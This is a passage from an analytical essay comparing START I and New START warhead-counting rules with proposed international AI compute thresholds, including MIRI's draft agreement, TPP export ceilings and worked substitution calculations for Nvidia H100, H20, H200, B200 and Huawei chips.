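| 10 SS-18 missiles | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 16 SS-N-18 missiles | 16 | 48 | 48 |
| 20 SS-11 missiles with three warheads each | 20 | 20 | 60 |
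| 20 SS-25 missiles | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 10 bombers with 16 cruise missiles each | 10 | 80 | 160 |
| 4 bombers with four bombs each | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| **Total** | **80** | **272** | **404** |

The force carries nearly 50% more warheads than its declared total, and ten aircraft account for most of the gap. The rules can also overcount. If crews removed two SS-18s for repair, the force would still count as 272 warheads with 20 fewer in place. An American B-52H bomber beyond the first 150 would count as 20 warheads even if it was one of those equipped for 12, unless the United States declared the 12-warhead version separately.

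If fully used, the cruise-missile discount could leave uncounted 1,500 American warheads (ten on each of 150 bombers) and 1,440 Soviet ones (eight on each of 180). The two sides chose the numbers so that these totals would be close. With the discount, an American force at 6,000 accountable warheads could carry 7,500 or more.

The discount made the headline number a poor guide to the arsenals, but it gave both parties a reason to rely more on bombers, which are slower than missiles. Shifting from missiles to bombers was the easiest way to fit more weapons under the ceiling. The negotiators knew that limits encourage substitution, and they used this to push both forces towards the weapons they considered safer. Counting real warheads would have been more accurate but would have removed that incentive.

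### Spare missiles and other ways round

The main ceilings covered only deployed weapons. A country could have obeyed all of them and still kept a warehouse of spare missiles to load after firing the first ones. The treaty's fourth and fifth articles largely list the ways a country might do this.

The drafters banned systems for rapid reloading, which they defined as refilling a silo in under 12 hours or a mobile launcher in under four. They also limited the spares at each base. A silo base could have two spare missiles and six sets of loading equipment, or four spares and two sets. A country might then store its spares just outside the base, so with some exceptions storage sites had to be at least 100 kilometres from launchers of the same missile. It might claim that the spares were for testing, so the treaty limited the number of missiles at test ranges and, in the long run, allowed only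 40 test launchers. Many old missiles had been turned into space rockets, and a country might claim that its spares were too, so each country could have only five space-launch sites that used them.

Spare mobile missiles were limited to 250, and according to the commentary, this was the only provision that required anyone to destroy a ballistic missile. The cuts in deployed missiles required the parties to destroy or convert launchers, but a missile taken out of a scrapped silo could go into storage. Anyone who read only the headline numbers would probably have assumed that the missiles had to be destroyed too.

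Some of the extra limits did very little. At Soviet insistence, the parties agreed to keep certain stores of bomber weapons 100 kilometres from air bases, to match the rule for missiles. According to the commentary, this had little practical effect, and the treaty contained no specific means of checking it. An additional limit should prevent a party from doing something dangerous that the other limits would allow. The heavy-missile sublimit and the rules on spares clearly do this, but the rule on bomber stores and the separate limit of 1,540 do not.

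### How long the treaty was

In the main text of START I, as published by the State Department, Article II contains all the limits in the first table and takes up less than two pages. Article III, which explains how to count, takes up about eight.

Nine documents besides the main text are legally part of the treaty. Two are annexes, one of definitions and one of agreed statements that clarify the articles. Six are protocols, which cover inspections, notifications, throw-weight, missile-test data, the conversion or elimination of weapons, and the joint commission that handled questions about compliance. The ninth is the data memorandum. The inspection protocol has 12 annexes of its own, and the memorandum has ten. The president asked the Senate to consent to the main text and all nine of these documents.

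They came with four separate agreements, seven binding letters, 12 joint statements, 20 other statements, two political declarations and some letters between ministers. In all, there were more than 50 documents, not counting the ministers' letters. One of the agreements, which lists the coordinates of the sites, was secret.

Many of these pages dealt with verification, including over 80 kinds of notification. Others clarified how the limits applied in unusual cases. One agreed statement covered three Soviet bombers converted to carry outsized cargo, such as the Soviet space shuttle. Another covered engineering models of silos at an air force base in Utah. The Soviet Union promised in a letter to eliminate at least 22 heavy-missile launchers a year. It had to destroy the silos because, the Federation of American Scientists explains, a silo merely converted for another missile might later have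 been converted back. The delegations also agreed a statement about rocket fuel, reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Joint Statements* (1991). Their procedures for destroying mobile missiles assumed that both countries cast solid fuel directly into the motor, where nobody could remove it without destroying it, and the statement also addressed a change in that method.

NTI concludes that START I proved "excessively complicated, cumbersome and expensive" to continue. It also says that the treaty's limits on warheads and delivery vehicles soon became outdated, while its verification arrangements stayed useful to the end. This is a stronger argument against the numerical limits than against the treaty's detail, because the long technical documents made verification possible.

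### The same argument about chips

Advocates of a composite cap on AI hardware reason much as critics of the launcher ceilings did. They say designers choose how to balance a chip's speed, memory and networking, so a ceiling on speed alone treats quite different chips as equal.

They add that the error will grow once the ceiling exists. Designers who are not allowed to add speed will spend the money on faster memory and better links, which improve the chip without counting against the ceiling. Training runs often achieve only a third to a half of their chips' quoted speed, so there is room for such improvements. Operators can also have one group of chips read prompts and another, with fast memory, write the answers.

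START I contains some useful precedents for multi-parameter caps. A chip's owner can run it below full speed or switch off some of its links, which resembles downloading. An agreement could copy the 40% rule and count such a chip at no less than a fixed share of what its design could deliver. It could also give credit for a switched-off link only if the owner had physically destroyed it, although the missile-platform rule shows that this achieves little unless the agreement defines destruction and provides a way to check it.

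The precedent is weaker for AI chips in two respects. START I's negotiators aimed their sublimits at particular weapons because the American side was fairly sure that fast missiles with many warheads were the most dangerous. There is no comparable agreement on whether chips suited to training or to answering queries are more dangerous. Drafters could respond by capping every important measure, but they would then need definitions that work for unfamiliar designs. Some chips, for example, keep their working memory on the processor instead of in separate modules. Such a chip would count as zero under a limit on the bandwidth of separate modules, however quickly it read its memory.

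The other weakness is that a table of chip types would need frequent additions, because chip companies bring out new designs far more often than governments deploy new missiles. The memorandum had to assign warheads to only 18 types of ballistic missile, many of which had been in service for years. START I's rule for new types avoided negotiation in most cases, because the owner's flight tests determined how many warheads to assign. But for a missile with a fundamentally new front section, the two sides still had to agree in the joint commission on how to apply the 40% rule. The treaty allowed each country only two such missile types while it was in force.

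## The case for one headline number with detailed rules beneath it

In July 2009, in the last data exchange under START I, the treaty's counting rules credited the United States with more than 5,900 warheads, although it had deployed about 2,200. They credited Russia with almost 3,900, when most analysts believed it had deployed 2,600 to 2,700. These figures come from *New START* (2010), an article by Pifer, a retired American diplomat. The rules counted each Trident D-5 submarine missile as eight warheads, for example, even though most of the missiles, if not all, carried fewer.

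The two countries signed New START the following April. Its one famous number was 1,550 deployed warheads, and long accompanying documents defined what counted as a deployed warhead. This design is attractive because leaders and legislators can debate a number they can remember while specialists write the rules that give it meaning. But people who know only the number may misunderstand what the two sides have agreed to.

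### Two ceilings that became three

The central article of New START takes up less than a page. From seven years after the treaty took effect, neither side could have more than:

- 1,550 warheads on deployed missiles and bombers
- 700 deployed missiles and bombers
- 800 missile launchers and bombers in all, deployed or not

A missile counts as deployed when it is in its launcher. A nuclear-armed bomber counts as deployed unless it is a test aircraft or is at a repair or production plant. Each side could choose its own mix of silos, mobile launchers, submarines and bombers within the limits.

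Presidents Obama and Medvedev had planned only two ceilings. In July 2009 they agreed to set the warhead limit between 1,500 and 1,675 and the delivery vehicle limit between 500 and 1,100, according to a summary by the U.S. Department of Defense. The negotiators added the limit of 800 later. Without it, a country could have kept hundreds of empty silos, which don't count as deployed, and filled them if the treaty broke down.

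The gap between the 700 and 800 limits also suited the US Navy, which expected to have up to two Trident submarines in long overhauls at any time, as the U.S. State Department's *Deployed and Non-Deployed Launchers* (2010) explains. Crews unload a submarine's 24 missiles before an overhaul, so the 48 tubes on two submarines would count toward the 800 limit but not the 700.

New START's headline number made the cut look bigger than it was. Its limit of 1,550 warheads is 74% below START I's 6,000, but the two treaties counted warheads differently. The number of warheads the United States actually deployed fell by about 30%, from about 2,200 to 1,550.

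### What the negotiators left out

New START had none of START I's sublimits, and the negotiators changed or dropped much else.

| | START I | New START |
|---|---|---|
| Sublimits on particular kinds of missile | Several | None |
| Total throw-weight | 3,600 tonnes | No limit |
| Warheads on a missile | A fixed number for each type | The number on that missile |
| A nuclear-armed bomber | Usually ten (American) or eight (Soviet) with long-range cruise missiles, otherwise one | One |
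| A silo or submarine tube with no missile in it | Nearly always counted as deployed until its owner destroyed it | Counts only towards the 800 |
| Bombers and submarine tubes converted to conventional weapons | Still counted | Don't count |
| Data broadcast by missiles in test flights | Open to the other side, with few exceptions | Shared for at most five launches a year |
| The Russian factory for mobile missiles at Votkinsk | Permanent American monitors | No permanent monitors |

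Pifer gives several reasons for dropping the sublimits. With the Cold War over, neither side felt it needed to shape the other's force. The SS-18 heavy missiles were ageing, and the factory that had built them was now in Ukraine, so the Americans saw no reason to use bargaining power on them. The Americans had also feared in 1991 that Russia would build mobile missiles by the hundred, but it had built them slowly. Woolf adds that by 2010 the two governments cared much less about blocking possible evasion than about maintaining cooperation and openness.

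These reasons all concern Russia's condition and its relations with the United States in 2010. They explain why the negotiators could do without sublimits by then, but they don't suggest that the sublimits were a mistake in 1991. Two suspicious governments drafting a first agreement would be in a situation more like the one in 1991.

START I's rule on empty launchers had become outdated. After the United States retired its Peacekeeper missiles, their empty silos still counted as deployed. So did 96 tubes on four submarines that the navy had converted to carry cruise missiles, though the tubes could no longer hold ballistic missiles. Some stored submarine missiles counted as deployed and others did not, depending on how many tubes the fleet had. New START counts a launcher as deployed if it contains a missile, which is closer to the word's ordinary meaning. But the treaty also required each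 side to notify the other whenever it put a missile into a launcher or took one out.

Counting real warheads also made it easier to comply by unloading missiles. START I had limited how much credit a country could get for removing warheads, and New START dropped those limits. The United States planned to meet the 1,550-warhead limit mainly by taking warheads off missiles and, at least at first, storing many of them. Pifer estimated that the United States could return to perhaps more than 3,000 deployed warheads within months. He presented this as insurance against Russian cheating, but a Russian planner could reasonably have seen the stored warheads as a threat.

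### One warhead per bomber

The exact count applied only to missiles. Neither country routinely keeps nuclear weapons on its bombers, so the same method would have counted every bomber as zero. The negotiators settled on one warhead per bomber, which Pifer calls "somewhat arbitrary".

The State Department, in its analysis printed with the treaty text in the U.S. Senate's *Treaty with Russia on Measures for Further Reduction and Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (2010), also defends the low figure by arguing that bombers are unsuited to a surprise attack. START I gave bombers a smaller discount for the same reason. A Soviet bomber with 16 cruise missiles, which usually counted as eight warheads under START I, would count as one under New START.

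Suppose every bomber can carry 16 nuclear weapons. All three hypothetical forces in this table have exactly 700 deployed delivery vehicles and 1,550 warheads under New START's rules.

| Missiles | Bombers | Warheads on missiles | Warheads counted | Warheads with every bomber loaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 0 | 1,550 | 1,550 | 1,550 |
| 640 | 60 | 1,490 | 1,550 | 2,450 |
| 500 | 200 | 1,350 | 1,550 | 4,550 |

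With 60 bombers, the force can deliver 58% more warheads than its official total. If each bomber counted as eight warheads, as under START I, the same force would count as 1,970 and exceed the limit. A country that replaced a single-warhead missile with a bomber would gain 15 weapons without changing its official warhead or launcher totals. On an ordinary day, the official total overstates the force, because the bombers are empty and only 1,490 warheads are ready to use.

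The loophole mattered less in practice than the table suggests. Bombers are expensive, and the Americans planned to reduce their nuclear bomber force by converting their B-2s and some of their B-52s to conventional weapons. To exploit the loophole, a country would also need enough bombs and cruise missiles in storage to load all its aircraft. The treaty did not limit those stores, and the State Department's analysis lists them as a subject for later talks.

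The rule therefore seems a fair bargain, but it is strange to find it beneath a number that sounds like a count. Like START I, New START uses "warhead" as a unit of account. Each unit on a missile is an object that an inspector could look at, while the number assigned to a bomber is set by convention.

### Where the detail went

The White House's *Key Facts about the New START Treaty* describes three tiers of increasing detail, all legally binding: the treaty, a Protocol and technical annexes to the Protocol. The treaty has 16 articles and fills 17 typed pages in the text President Obama sent to the Senate. The Protocol has ten parts, and its annexes cover inspections, notifications and data from missile tests. Three separate statements, two about missile defence and one about an old American missile, were not binding.

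The page counts in the State Department's article-by-article analysis are a rough measure of how much there was to explain at each level. The analysis has 22 pages on the treaty, 91 on the Protocol and 78 on the annexes, so nearly nine-tenths of it covers the lower tiers. Inspections alone take up 80 of the 191 pages.

The Protocol opens with definitions of 90 terms, which take up about 15 pages, almost as many as the whole treaty. Several of them are necessary just to apply the rule of one warhead per bomber:

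- The rule applies to a "deployed heavy bomber", which must be a heavy bomber equipped for nuclear armaments.
- A bomber is "heavy" if its range is over 8,000 kilometres or if it carries long-range nuclear cruise missiles.
- An aircraft's "range" is how far it can fly without refuelling when it starts with full tanks and 7,500 kilograms of weapons and lands with no more than 5% of its fuel.
- A cruise missile is "long-range" if it can fly more than 600 kilometres.

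Nuclear and conventional bombers of the same type must also look different enough for satellites or inspectors to tell them apart.

Missiles needed such rules too. Conventional warheads on long-range missiles count towards the 1,550, so inspectors do not have to tell them apart from nuclear ones. But missiles also carry decoys and ballast. An agreed statement in the Protocol therefore excludes non-nuclear objects from the count if the missile carries at least one nuclear warhead, and inspectors may check the objects with radiation detectors. Nine other agreed statements cover matters such as one type of converted American bomber, five silos in California that hold missile interceptors, and customs duties.

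Before the text of New START was public, Pifer reported that the treaty had no rule about what made a missile a new type. The final Protocol does have one. A missile is of a new type if it differs from earlier ones in its number of stages, in the type of propellant in any stage, or by more than 3% in certain dimensions. But Pifer was right about the most important change, which is that the rule no longer determines how many warheads a missile counts for.

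There were also minor numerical limits besides the three ceilings. Each side could have no more than ten test bombers, because inspectors had no right to examine them. A missile in transit between bases had to arrive within 30 days. Each silo base could have only one training silo for each type of missile there.

New START dropped some of START I's complexity, including the rules that shaped each side's mix of weapons and those on throw-weight and credit for removed warheads. The definitions and procedures for counting and checking survived in simplified form, mostly in the lower tiers. Woolf, for example, calls the rules for converting or eliminating weapons far less demanding than START I's.

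The detailed rules also left some questions unsettled. The treaty allowed either side to raise a "new kind" of strategic weapon in a joint commission. During the negotiations, the Americans said they would not consider every new long-range weapon covered, and specifically excluded future non-nuclear weapons that fell outside the treaty's definitions. If Russia objected, the United States would have to try to resolve the matter with it. Such a commission lets the parties deal with new cases without renegotiating the 1,550 limit, and lets them sign a treaty while still disagreeing about what it covers.

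The United States and Russia had inspected each other's forces for 15 years before New START, so its drafters could start with START I's verification measures and remove what they no longer needed. They could write "the number of reentry vehicles" on each missile and rely on inspectors who already knew how to count them. The first drafters of an AI agreement will lack this advantage.

### The numbers in the AI drafts

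Published proposals for AI agreements mostly follow the same design, with a few prominent numbers on top. Koopmanschap and Barten compared the thresholds in eight of them. Four set no threshold because they focus on verification methods and leave the level for others to decide. The four that do, all from 2025, are the draft by Scher and colleagues, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre.

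| | Al Ramiah and colleagues | Scher and colleagues | Miotti and colleagues | Aguirre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prohibited** | | | | |
| Training run (FLOP) | 10<sup>25</sup> | 10<sup>24</sup> | 10<sup>27</sup> | 10<sup>27</sup> |
| Further training of a finished model (FLOP) | none | 10<sup>23</sup> | none | none |
| Speed of a cluster (FLOP/s) | none | none | 10<sup>19</sup> | 10<sup>20</sup> |
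| **Allowed with a licence or monitoring** | | | | |
| Training run (FLOP) | none | 10<sup>22</sup> | 10<sup>25</sup> | 10<sup>25</sup> |
| Further training of a finished model | none | none | if it makes the model more capable | none |
| Speed of a cluster (FLOP/s) | none | 16 H100s | 10<sup>17</sup> | 10<sup>18</sup> |

Miotti and colleagues would require licences in the lower tier, as would Aguirre, while Scher and colleagues would require monitoring. If the speeds refer to 16-bit arithmetic, 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s is about 100 H100s and 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s is about 100,000.

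The proposals set every prohibition at a power of ten, but they disagree widely about the level. The highest limit on training runs is 1,000 times the lowest, whereas the top of the warhead range that the two presidents gave their negotiators in 2009 was only about 12% above the bottom. The proposals do agree on the spacing of the tiers. Wherever one sets both a prohibition and a lower threshold for the same thing in the same unit, the prohibition is 100 times higher. None of the proposals gives a technical reason for that ratio, at least as Koopmanschap and Barten summarise them.

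Miotti and colleagues propose the same headline cap as Aguirre, 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, but a lower limit on cluster speed. A cluster running at Aguirre's limit would reach 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in about four months, while one at Miotti's limit would need more than three years. In practice, Miotti's ban on large clusters would therefore stop most such runs before the ban on large runs did. Someone comparing only the headline numbers would think the two proposals equally strict.

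No threshold in the comparison limits memory bandwidth. Five of the eight proposals restrict bandwidth or delay as part of their hardware controls, but the comparison gives no figures for these restrictions. The draft by Scher and colleagues comes closest to a composite cap, but only in the definitions beneath its headline number.

### Inside "16 H100s"

The "16 H100s" in the comparison is short for the largest cluster that Scher and colleagues would allow outside monitored facilities. In their draft, the limit depends on a definition with several parts.

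A cluster exceeds the limit if its chips have more computing speed than 16 H100s (15,824 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic) or more memory (1,280 gigabytes). Chips in different machines belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between the machines add up to more than 25 gigabits a second, or if their owner has networked them to work together.

| Chips | One cluster? | Size in H100-equivalents | Needs monitoring? |
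|---|---|---|---|
| Two servers in one building, with eight H100s each | Yes, same place | 16 | No, because the limit is *more than* 16 |
| Three such servers in one building | Yes, same place | 24 | Yes |
| Ten H100s in each of two cities, on separate jobs, linked at 10 gigabits a second | No | 10 and 10 | No |
| The same chips, linked at 40 gigabits a second | Yes, by bandwidth | 20 | Yes |
| The same chips, linked at 10 gigabits a second and training one model | Yes, joint work | 20 | Yes |
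| Nine chips in one building, each as fast as an H100 but with twice its memory | Yes, same place | 9 by speed, 18 by memory | Yes |

Three eight-chip servers in one building is the draft's own example, and the other cases apply the definition to hypothetical owners.

Scher and colleagues wanted a limit that ordinary people would not break by accident. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and few individuals own that many. A link of 25 gigabits a second is faster than internet connections outside data centres. The memory test is meant to stop a developer from spreading a prohibited training run over many small groups of chips.

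They made speed the main measure because they think it matters more for AI training than any other feature of a chip, including memory. This is reasonable because their agreement aims to prevent the training of more capable models, and they say that restricting the use of finished models would require more intrusive measures. A limit meant to restrict how many queries a country can answer would need a different unit, such as memory bandwidth.

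The memory test measures capacity but not bandwidth, which is how fast a chip reads its memory. Sixteen chips with an H100's processing speed and memory capacity but three times its bandwidth would still count as 16, although they could answer some queries about three times as fast.

A nearly identical definition in If Anyone Builds It's *Article II* has no memory test, so it would leave the nine large-memory chips in the table unmonitored. Both drafts have the same headline number, 16, and a journalist would probably report them as the same proposal.

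Several other parts of the definition would need work. The draft doesn't specify how close chips must be to count as being in the same place, though its example implies that one building is close enough. The bandwidth test adds up the links between all the machines. Read literally, it would treat 30 offices, each with a single H100 and a connection of 1 gigabit a second, as one cluster of 30, even though each link is far below 25 gigabits a second. The draft also leaves the precise definition of an "AI chip" to an unwritten annex. Scher and colleagues concede that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips, and they rely on total computing capacity instead.

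They acknowledge that a real agreement would need many more details and that most of their numbers are guesses. They also point out that the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty leaves the details of inspections to later agreements between each country and the International Atomic Energy Agency. That precedent supports settling inspection procedures later, but it gives less support for postponing the definition of what is being limited, since a government could hardly know what it was giving up without that definition.

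The draft also has rules against obvious evasions. Owners may not split up a large cluster to avoid monitoring, or move unmonitored chips from site to site. A broken or discarded chip counts as working until officials certify its destruction, so a room with 20 H100s, five of them broken, would still need monitoring.

This last rule resembles START I's treatment of empty silos, and it could cause the same kind of anomaly as old chips pile up. Like START I's rule, it also spares inspectors from having to decide whether a chip is really broken. New START tracked the status of each launcher instead. An AI agreement could do the same for chips, but only if owners reported every failure and inspectors could check the reports.

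### Why 10<sup>24</sup>

Scher and his co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California organisation that studies the dangers of advanced AI. They explain their thresholds at more length in MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*.

They would prefer to limit what a model can do. But nobody can measure a model's abilities until after training, and by then a dangerous model would already exist. Developers can estimate the FLOP of a training run before it starts, and inspectors who monitor the chips can check the total. FLOP is also roughly related to ability, though better data or methods can make a model more capable with the same computation.

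Choosing the level is the harder problem, because nobody knows how much computation it would take to train a dangerously capable AI. Researchers have found regular relationships between the size of a training run and how well a model predicts text. MIRI argues that these can't settle the question, because predicting text well doesn't translate directly into abilities in the world, and because the relationships assume that methods and data stay the same, when both are improving quickly.

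MIRI compares the situation to driving in fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where it is sensible to brake hard. The threshold is therefore below the computation used for several leading models of 2025. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10<sup>24</sup>. MIRI did not consider those models dangerous in the relevant sense. It estimates that a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would cost around a million dollars.

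Some of this margin allows for delay. MIRI cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold each year, and it assumes that an agreement would take effect one to two years after the proposal. By then, a run at the limit would be equivalent to roughly 3 to 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP with 2025 methods, which covers both of those models. The proposal would therefore hold new models to around the level of 2025's near-leading models. MIRI adds that progress has recently been faster than threefold a year, which would make the limit looser.

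Inspectors would notice a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP on 100,000 chips much more easily than a run of 10<sup>24</sup> on 1,000, which was a reason to choose a higher number. MIRI chose to give this little weight, and it admits that nobody could reliably monitor clusters as small as its own limit of 16 H100s.

These reasons support a limit somewhat below the leading models, but they don't favour 10<sup>24</sup> over 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> or 2 × 10<sup>24</sup>. MIRI says it isn't tied to the number. The exact figure seems to have been chosen because it is round, much as Schelling thought would happen in a negotiation where several nearby figures are equally defensible.

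The lower threshold is set at 10<sup>22</sup> because hobbyists won't cross it by accident and models trained at that scale have so far seemed harmless. Between the two thresholds, developers could train models only with methods from an approved list, so that inspectors could spot new methods.

The separate limit of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP covers further training of existing models. In mid-2025, Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models that had already used more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Many of their developers had published the weights, so an agreement could not realistically take those models back. Without the separate limit, a developer could start with DeepSeek-R1 and legally add up to a quarter as much training as it had already received. The limit reduces this to 2.5%. The definitions don't specify whether several rounds of further training on the same model add up. If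 the rounds are counted separately, ten rounds just under the limit would come to nearly 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

The draft also makes its headline number easy to change. The head of the agreement's technical body could alter the training thresholds or the cluster limit immediately if waiting would be dangerous. The change would lapse after 30 days unless approved by a council, initially made up of the United States and China, each with a veto. New START's limit of 1,550 was part of the treaty text. An adjustable number is more useful when the technology moves quickly, but it is harder for a negotiator to hold firm on, because the other side knows it can change.

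How often the prohibited level would have to change depends on the draft's least conspicuous provision, a ban on research into better training methods. If research continued and the computation needed for a given level of ability kept falling threefold a year, that level would have to drop from 10<sup>24</sup> to about 4 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP within five years to keep the abilities of permitted models from rising. That is below the draft's current monitoring threshold, and 16 H100s at full speed could reach it in about three days.

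## How much a single compute ceiling leaves open to substitution

If negotiators limit AI hardware by a single measure, they will probably choose TPP, since American officials already use it to limit exports of computing power. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 capped total TPP for each of dozens of countries, including India, Israel and Poland, according to the law firm Hughes Hubbard & Reed's guide *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025). The government never enforced the caps and withdrew them in November 2026, but the rule that withdrew them also uses TPP. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows that the centre will give a company from China, or from one of about twenty other places, access to more than 12 million TPP.

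That is the computing power of about 750 Nvidia H100s or H200s, according to an estimate relayed by The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as the H100 but has 43% more memory bandwidth, according to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H200 SXM*. A data centre that replaced its H100s with the same number of H200s would gain that bandwidth without coming any closer to the limit.

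### The substitution factor

The *substitution factor* measures this gap as the amount of an uncapped resource a party can hold while obeying the cap, divided by the amount in a reference fleet at the cap. The neighbours who replaced their ten-tonne lorries with forty-tonne ones had a factor of 4. For a TPP ceiling that leaves memory bandwidth uncapped, the old chip's TPP divided by the new chip's gives the number of new chips that can replace each old one. Multiplying that number by the ratio of new to old bandwidth gives the factor. Replacing H100s with H200s gives 1 × 4.8 ÷ 3.35, or about 1.4.

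The factor is much larger for Nvidia's H20, which the company designed in 2023 for sale in China. The H20 lacks most of the H100's arithmetic speed but has slightly faster memory.

| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| TPP | 15,840 | 2,368 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) | 3.35 | 4.0 |
| Memory capacity (gigabytes) | 80 | 96 |
| Bandwidth of links to other chips (gigabytes a second) | 900 | 900 |
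| Maximum power (watts) | 700 | 400 |

TPP is easy to miscalculate. The formula in the draft from If Anyone Builds It excludes sparsity, a shortcut in which a chip skips multiplications by zero. Nvidia's data sheet for the H100 advertises 3,958 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, but only with sparsity. Without it, the chip performs 1,979 trillion. Multiplying 1,979 by 8 bits gives a TPP of 15,832, which matches the draft's figure apart from rounding. Using the advertised speed would give twice the correct TPP.

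TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024) gives the H20's speed as 296 trillion operations a second but doesn't state the length of the numbers. If they were 16-bit numbers, the TPP would be 4,736 and the substitution factor would be half as large. Architects' Tech Alliance's *Analysis of Nvidia’s China‑Specific Cut‑Down GPUs* lists 296 trillion for 8-bit numbers and 148 trillion for 16-bit ones, so the TPP is 2,368 either way.

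### Adding ceilings one at a time

Suppose an agreement allows each party 158.4 million TPP. One party fills its allowance with 10,000 H100s, which have a combined memory bandwidth of 33,500 terabytes a second. The other buys H20s instead. It can have about 66,900 of them, or 6.7 for every H100, and each has 19% more memory bandwidth than an H100. Their combined bandwidth is nearly 268,000 terabytes a second, eight times that of the H100s, although the two fleets have almost the same total TPP.

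Memory bandwidth matters for answering queries because the tokens per second a chip can generate for one user cannot exceed its memory bandwidth divided by the bytes read per token. For the 70-billion-weight model, which takes up 38 gigabytes, the limit is 88 tokens a second on an H100 and 105 on an H20. If every chip held its own copy of the model and served one user, the H100 fleet could generate about 880,000 tokens a second and the H20 fleet about 7 million.

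Before Nvidia's new chips for China went on sale, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023), of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, wrote that one of them was over 20% faster than the H100 at running language models. That is close to the speedup one would expect from the H20's extra memory bandwidth.

The next table shows how many H20s the rival could hold as the agreement adds further ceilings. Each ceiling is set at the 10,000 H100s' combined total of the quantity it limits.

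| Ceilings in force | H20s allowed | Share of the TPP allowance used | Substitution factor for memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 66,892 | 100% | 8.0 |
| TPP and power | 17,500 | 26% | 2.1 |
| TPP, power and memory bandwidth | 8,375 | 13% | 1 |
| TPP and memory capacity | 8,333 | 12% | 1.0 |

The power ceiling closes most of the gap. It also discourages substitution, because a party that still wants H20s has to give up three-quarters of its arithmetic. The bandwidth ceiling then brings the factor to 1 by definition, since it caps the resource in question, but it adds much less than the power ceiling does.

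A ceiling on memory capacity is a better second measure than one on power, since it does as well on its own as ceilings on power and bandwidth do together. An H100 and an H20 each take about 24 milliseconds to read their whole memory, so limiting a party's total memory comes close to limiting its total bandwidth. The 1,280-gigabyte limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues would allow 13 unmonitored H20s, which have slightly less bandwidth than 16 H100s. The draft from If Anyone Builds It, which has no memory limit, would allow 107 unmonitored H20s, which have eight times the bandwidth of 16 H100s.

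### What the factor of 8 assumes

The calculation assumes each chip serves one user at a time. With batching, each added user adds arithmetic but no extra reading of weights, so arithmetic eventually becomes the bottleneck. In 16-bit arithmetic, this happens at about 10 users for an H20 and about 80 for an H100. Above 80 users, arithmetic limits both fleets, and they produce the same number of tokens because they have the same total TPP.

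| Users served in each pass | H20 fleet's output as a multiple of the H100 fleet's, TPP ceiling only | The same, with a power ceiling added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 8.0 | 2.1 |
| 20 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| 40 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| 80 | 1.0 | 0.3 |

The table overstates how effective batching is. A chip also stores data on each user's conversation, which it rereads for every token and can't share between users. When conversations are long, reading this data uses much of the bandwidth, and the H20's advantage lasts to larger batches. SemiAnalysis says the H200's larger and faster memory matters most in this situation. The useful factor for a TPP ceiling is therefore between 1 and 8, depending on the service, and is closer to 8 for a party that wants quick answers to long prompts.

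Training gains much less, because arithmetic limits most of the work and the H20 fleet has no more arithmetic capacity. An agreement that only aimed to prevent large training runs could tolerate an eightfold difference in memory bandwidth. Reinforcement learning is a partial exception. The model writes many trial answers and learns from the ones that score well, so generating them faster speeds up training.

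The example also leaves out networking. The H20 fleet has 6.7 times as many chips to house and connect. It also has 6.7 times the total link bandwidth, which the TPP ceiling also doesn't limit. But models too big for one chip have to pass data between several, and the extra switches and cables cost money and add delay.

### Other chips

The H20 is unusually lopsided, so it helps to repeat the exercise with two more ordinary chips. These are Nvidia's B200, from the Blackwell generation that followed the H100 and H200, and the Ascend 910C, from the Chinese company Huawei. The figures for both are the makers' own, rounded.

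| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) | Chips allowed by the TPP ceiling | Factor, TPP ceiling only | Factor, TPP and power ceilings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4.0 | 66,892 | 8.0 | 2.1 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,840 | 4.8 | 10,000 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8.0 | 4,400 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 12,032 | 3.2 | 13,165 | 1.3 | 1.3 at most |

The steep fall from 8 to 2.1 does not appear with these chips. The TPP ceiling alone keeps the factor below 1.5. Adding the power ceiling changes nothing for the H200 or the B200, because a fleet of either reaches the TPP ceiling first. The effect on the 910C depends on how much power it draws. Above about 670 watts per chip, a 910C fleet would have less memory bandwidth than the H100 fleet.

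A single ceiling would therefore be fairly tight if everyone kept buying balanced chips, but it gives them a reason to stop. A party that wanted to serve more users would ask for a chip like the H20, which Nvidia has already shown it can make. A power ceiling could also leave open more than 2.1, because a chip with twice the H20's bandwidth per watt would double that figure.

A bandwidth ceiling can also miss chips that keep their working memory on the processor. The January 2026 export rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security counts bandwidth only to DRAM, the memory that sits in separate chips beside the processor. *Nvidia's dedicated inference accelerator Groq 3 LPX enters full production* (Wheatley, 2026) reported in August that Nvidia's Groq 3 processors had entered full production. These processors work mainly from built-in memory, which they can read at about 150 terabytes a second,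 45 times the H100's rate, and the rule counts little or none of that bandwidth. The figure overstates what a single chip can do, because each chip has so little memory that dozens would have to share the 38-gigabyte model.

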